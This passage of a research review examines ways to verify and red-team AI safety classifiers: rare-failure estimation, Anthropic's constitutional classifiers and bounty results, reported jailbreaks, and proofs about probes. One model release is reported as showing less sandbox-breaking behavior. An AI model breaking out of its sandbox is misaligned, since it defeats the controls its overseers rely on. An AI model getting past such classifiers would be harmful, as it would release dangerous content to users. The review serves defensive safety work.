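| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |

Each shorter proof gives a weaker bound because the explanation doesn't account for everything in the weights. The proof has to assume that the unexplained remainders combine in the most harmful way, although in practice they are small and mostly harmless. Gross and colleagues identify this buildup of error as the main obstacle. The same problem makes interval bounds useless in deep networks. The proofs also concern average accuracy, so a model proved 95.3% accurate may still fail on one input in 21.

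*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method mainly as a way to test explanations, because a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound. That use does not require large models, but a guarantee for a reward model would need a nearly complete explanation of billions of weights.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer who cannot prove that failures are absent might settle for knowing how rare they are. Random sampling can't measure a probability of one in a billion with a budget of 65,000 runs, because it will almost certainly find no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares alternatives to random sampling for estimating such small probabilities.

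Their transformers had one, two or four layers. They tested methods for estimating how often random text from a specified source makes the model choose a particular next token. They selected tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, and gave each method 65,536 model calls.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a skewed source in which failures are common, then corrects for the skew. Suppose a model fails exactly when the text contains a word that occurs in one of every million texts. If the skewed source includes the word half the time, each failure gets a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Half the samples fail, so the average is 10⁻⁶, which is the true failure rate. One version adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search that Christian and colleagues used on reward models. This kind of estimator has to find failures before it can count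 them, so it misses the same ones an attack would miss.

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a target token without finding any input that produces it. The main version splits each recorded activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

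Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the other approach. If a network computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but they could still estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. An estimate might therefore reveal a risk of failure even when no attack can find an input that causes it. However, the estimate is not a bound and may be too high or too low.

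The scores also depended on a correction that used the known true probabilities. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs this way because many raw estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula can't handle. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would know these probabilities in a real deployment, and propose a score that accepts zeros. They also propose a new estimator that reaches a rare event through a series of easier steps. For example, six steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a million. When over- and underestimates counted equally, the new estimator was more accurate than activation extrapolation on the same one- and four-layer model sizes, and about as accurate on the two-layer size. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could score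 better because it tends to overestimate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to simpler networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that the aim is to predict a network's outputs from its weights more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for wide feed-forward networks with random weights, without running the network on any input. Training makes the problem hard. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained networks.

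## Could exact search complement red-teaming of frontier systems?

Developers of frontier models test their safety classifiers mainly by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. A red team can attack the whole system, including the backbone that no solver can encode, but finding no problem doesn't prove that none exists. Exact search can provide that proof, though only for small parts of the system or small sets of texts.

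### The deployed classifiers and their record

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's system. Language models guided by a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, generate training examples for two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the response as the model produces it and can stop it partway. The researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

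That prototype refused far more requests than later versions. An improved version added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary traffic refused and 23.7% to computing costs. It blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The 3,000 hours apply to the prototype, not to this improved version.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. They counted a failure as high-risk if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

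| Design | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

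Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design, which Anthropic built for production. Its refusal rate was 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of requests were refused by mistake.

The failure counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. If the first and last designs had the same true failure rate per attempt, the last would show one failure or none about 15% of the time. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which they are not, and the questions and bounty terms also changed between tests. The third design gives direct evidence that a red team can miss jailbreaks. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak that answered every question in nearly full detail, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

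Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* traces the filters on Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, to these two papers. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of external bounty testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, but Anthropic disputed it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that by July a new classifier blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers a known attack, so it is weak evidence about how well the classifier blocks new ones.

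Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. In August, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Both figures measure changes in the number of blocks, so neither shows what share of harmless requests the filters still refuse.

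Other laboratories use similar designs. OpenAI has used a fast classifier to identify the topic of each request and send sensitive requests to a check that uses more compute, and Google DeepMind has developed probes for Gemini. In July 2026, FAR AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to break four models' safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Exact search could matter more for systems in which red teams now find few failures, because there is no use trying to prove that a system has no failures when $300 is enough to find one.

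### Proving that noise cannot change a verdict

The probe in Anthropic's production design is linear, so the exact bound for linear probes applies to it. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads every layer of a mid-sized model would have about 188,000 weights. The deployed score is a moving average over tokens, so noise of size r in the activations lowers it by at most r‖w‖.

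A proof about the final verdict must also account for both stages. The probe passes an exchange to the second classifier if its score exceeds a threshold. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, both taken before the sigmoid, and blocks the exchange if the total exceeds a second threshold. The second classifier takes the text itself as input, so noise in the guarded model's activations changes only the probe's score. Suppose the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives 2, with thresholds of 1 for escalation and 1.5 for blocking. The total is 2.55. The probe's score would have to fall by 2 for the exchange to no longer be escalated, but a fall of 1.05/0.55 = 1.91 is enough to bring the total down to 1.5. The exchange therefore stays blocked for any r below 1.91/‖w‖.

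If the developer knows how far the activations can move, this would rule out failures from rounding and batching on a given text, but not on a reworded version of the request. A red team can't easily test for such failures, because the noise depends on what else the server is processing. Because the lowest possible score doesn't depend on the threshold, a developer who narrows a safety margin by changing only the threshold could look up which proofs still hold. Retraining the probe would invalidate all of them.

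### Checking a cheap filter against a stronger one

In a two-stage system, the first stage should flag everything that the second would, and developers currently measure this on samples. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports a related comparison at Anthropic. Claude assesses each conversation right after responding, which takes little extra compute because it has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fable 5's assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These are averages over the conversations tested, and an attacker would aim for conversations like the 22% that Fable 5 missed.

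If a cheap filter and a strong filter read the same activations, it is feasible to prove that the cheap one misses nothing the strong one flags. For example, suppose the activations are two coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The strong filter flags a vector when a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1.4, and the cheap filter flags it when a₁ reaches a threshold. A linear program finds that the lowest a₁ among vectors the strong filter flags is 0.4, at (0.4, 1). The cheap filter therefore misses none of these vectors if its threshold is 0.4 or lower. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses some of them, such as (0.45, 1). If the strong filter is a small ReLU probe, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program, which current solvers can often handle at that size.

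Anthropic's production system doesn't fit this case, because its second classifier is a separate language model with its own backbone. The property may also not hold there. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the external classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did, and they attribute the combination's strength to this difference. Averaging scores works well when filters make different mistakes, but the system averages them only for inputs that the first stage sends to the second.

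### Measuring what the attacks miss

The earlier comparisons of attacks with exact solvers used small networks, but testers can run the same comparison on a deployed filter by enumeration. They could score every single-token insertion into a harmful prompt, identify the insertions that get past the filter, and count how many of those an automated attack finds.

This would give an exact miss rate for one tool on one set of edits. That rate might not hold for the broader strategies that people invent, or for tools that write new attacks. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it for new ones. No solver can enumerate everything such a tool might write.

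Developers could also train a test filter with planted weaknesses and see how many the red team finds. This needs no exact solver and works on a filter of any size, so it may be the better way to measure human red-teamers. But planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### Supplying hard cases for training

Anthropic already uses automatically generated attacks as training data. For a linear probe with weight vector w, training can use the exact worst case at every step without a solver. The ordinary loss on a harmful text with score s is −log σ(s). Replacing s with s − r‖w‖ gives the loss at the worst point in a ball of radius r. With s = 2 and r‖w‖ = 1.5, the worst-case score is 0.5, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.47. Training on this worst-case loss favors weights that leave a wide margin relative to their length.

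Finding the exact worst case for a small nonlinear probe requires a solver, but a fast attack may supply nearly the same training cases. On the safeNLP benchmark, a simple attack found every counterexample that the exact solvers found. Unlike an attack, a solver can also show when no counterexample remains and training can stop.

Some of these hard cases would be vectors that no text produces. Training a probe to flag them could also make it flag harmless texts with nearby vectors, which matters for a system that refuses only one request in 2,000.

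A counterexample that is a real text still needs a red team to judge its importance. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4 and considers four factors: how much new capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easily someone could discover it. If the capability gain is zero, so is the overall score. A nonsense string that gets past the classifier but produces no useful answer would therefore score 0, even if the classifier gives it the lowest harm score of any text.

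### Combining proofs about separate parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a proof about a system into proofs about its components. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies it to systems that contain neural networks. One proof shows that a component has a property under some assumption about its surroundings, and another shows that the surroundings satisfy the assumption. For a safety filter, the argument could have three steps:

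1. The backbone maps every text in the set S to a vector in a region R.
2. The head scores every vector in R above the threshold.
3. Whenever the score exceeds the threshold, the software withholds the response.

Together these steps prove that no text in S gets a response. Exact methods can establish step 2, and conventional software verification can establish step 3. Step 1 is as hard as bounding the backbone.

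Splitting the backbone into layers and verifying each one separately would make each proof smaller, but errors would still compound from layer to layer, as they do in bound propagation.

Tools for joining the proofs already exist. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses Vehicle, a language in which a developer writes a network's specification once. Vehicle can turn that specification into a loss function for training, queries for the solver Marabou, and code for a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. The developer then uses the proof assistant to verify the rest of the system. This work concerns controllers and other physical systems, where the network's inputs are measurements with known ranges.

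Step 3 deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of network verification. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty program, one report appeared to be a universal jailbreak but was caused by a fault in the deployment software. No proof about the classifier would have ruled that out. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives another example. When the cybersecurity classifiers detect a relevant request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. "Fable 5 never answers a flagged request" is a precise property of ordinary code. It applies to every text, and proving it requires no definition of harm.

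The table compares the five roles.

| Role | What exists | What is missing | What a proof would cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check a probe or head | Exact formulas for linear probes, solvers for small ReLU probes | A link from new wordings to regions of activations | Bounded noise on known texts |
| Compare two filters | Agreement measured on samples, exact methods for small networks | A method for filters with different backbones | Every vector in a region that both filters read |
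| Measure an attack's misses | Comparisons on small networks, enumeration of small edits | Evidence that miss rates carry over to human strategies | One attack on one finite set |
| Supply training cases | Worst-case training for probes | A way to turn vectors into texts | Regions around the training examples, if the final check succeeds |
| Combine component proofs | Assume-guarantee rules, Vehicle, software verification | A proof about the backbone | The surrounding code now, a set of texts only if the backbone proof existed |

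The first role and the software part of the last look the most practical, because they address failures that red teams would struggle to find and they don't require anyone to list the harmful texts.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want proofs to play a much larger role. *Provably safe systems* argues that the only path to guaranteed control of powerful AI is to build it so that it provably satisfies human-specified requirements. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, so society could require a system to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, even if nobody understands how the system works.

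Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader framework that combines a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification under that model. They compare advanced AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. They would make developers responsible for showing that a system is safe if it exceeds some threshold of risk or capability.

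The most common objection to the world model is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Supporters can reply that a guarantee may be a bound on probability, and that many useful properties concern only software. A claim about a classifier's score concerns only software, because the input and output are both digital. But the objection still applies fully to any claim that keeping the score high prevents harm in the world.

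Another objection is that the proofs would be too hard to find. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a realistic general AI safe without infeasible amounts of computation. Even modest transformers are hard to verify, which supports his view for existing weights. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal avoids part of the problem, because the verifier checks a proof about an action and doesn't have to analyze the network that suggested it. That works for an action such as installing a program with a stated property, but it doesn't help a harm classifier, which judges text for which no such proof exists.

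Deciding what to specify is even harder. Anthropic notes that security professionals do many of the same high-risk activities as attackers, and that the two differ in who they are and what they are authorized to do. The same text can therefore deserve an answer in one case and a refusal in another, so no set of texts captures the distinction. For Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block such requests for everyone until it can better identify legitimate users. Under that policy, the specification no longer depends on identity, but someone still has to decide which texts belong to the blocked category.

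In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and favors a mixture of approaches, but thinks many papers claim substantially more than they prove. The work on safety classifiers gives him some support, because a certificate for a classifier head over a box of vectors can easily be mistaken for a certificate for a filter over harmful prompts.

Critics also point out that engineers have had formal methods for decades and rarely use them. Some supporters accept this as evidence that the methods are difficult, but reply that AI will strengthen attackers and make mathematical work much easier. Developments since then have supported the second prediction.

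### Cheaper proofs from AI

Formal verification of software has traditionally required a lot of effort. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would change this because language models can write the proofs. The models' mistakes do little damage because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

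AI has improved quickly at formal proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the new model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

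These successes don't transfer directly to learned weights. A proof about code can follow the code's structure. If a loop reads a list one item at a time, a single statement that the position never exceeds the list's length covers every pass through the loop. A trained network has millions of units with different weights, and usually no known statement covers them all, so a proof usually has to work through a tree of cases. Someone might find a shorter proof, but for some networks there may be none.

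The properties to be proved are also harder to define for a classifier than for a program. "This program never reads outside its memory" has a precise meaning, but "this classifier catches harmful requests" depends on someone's judgment of what is harmful. After fixing one faulty line, a programmer can keep most of the proof, while retraining a classifier can change every weight and invalidate the entire proof.

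AI could still help by proving that the code around a classifier routes requests correctly, and that a network verifier or its proof checker has no bugs. It could also improve the search itself. *Learning to Split* (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning policy to choose which neuron a solver splits next. The policy solved more problems than Marabou's built-in rules and took less time on average, with the clearest gains on hard problems. A poor choice of neuron wastes time but doesn't invalidate the proof. Even with this kind of improvement, the search would be far too slow for a large backbone.

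The most ambitious possibility is to turn the network into code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR AI, describes an automated method that examined a small network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that does the same thing, and proved the program correct for all numbers. The proof covers only the program, so a developer would have to deploy the program or separately prove that the network matches it. Addition also has a short algorithm and an exact definition, but nobody has found either for recognizing harmful text.
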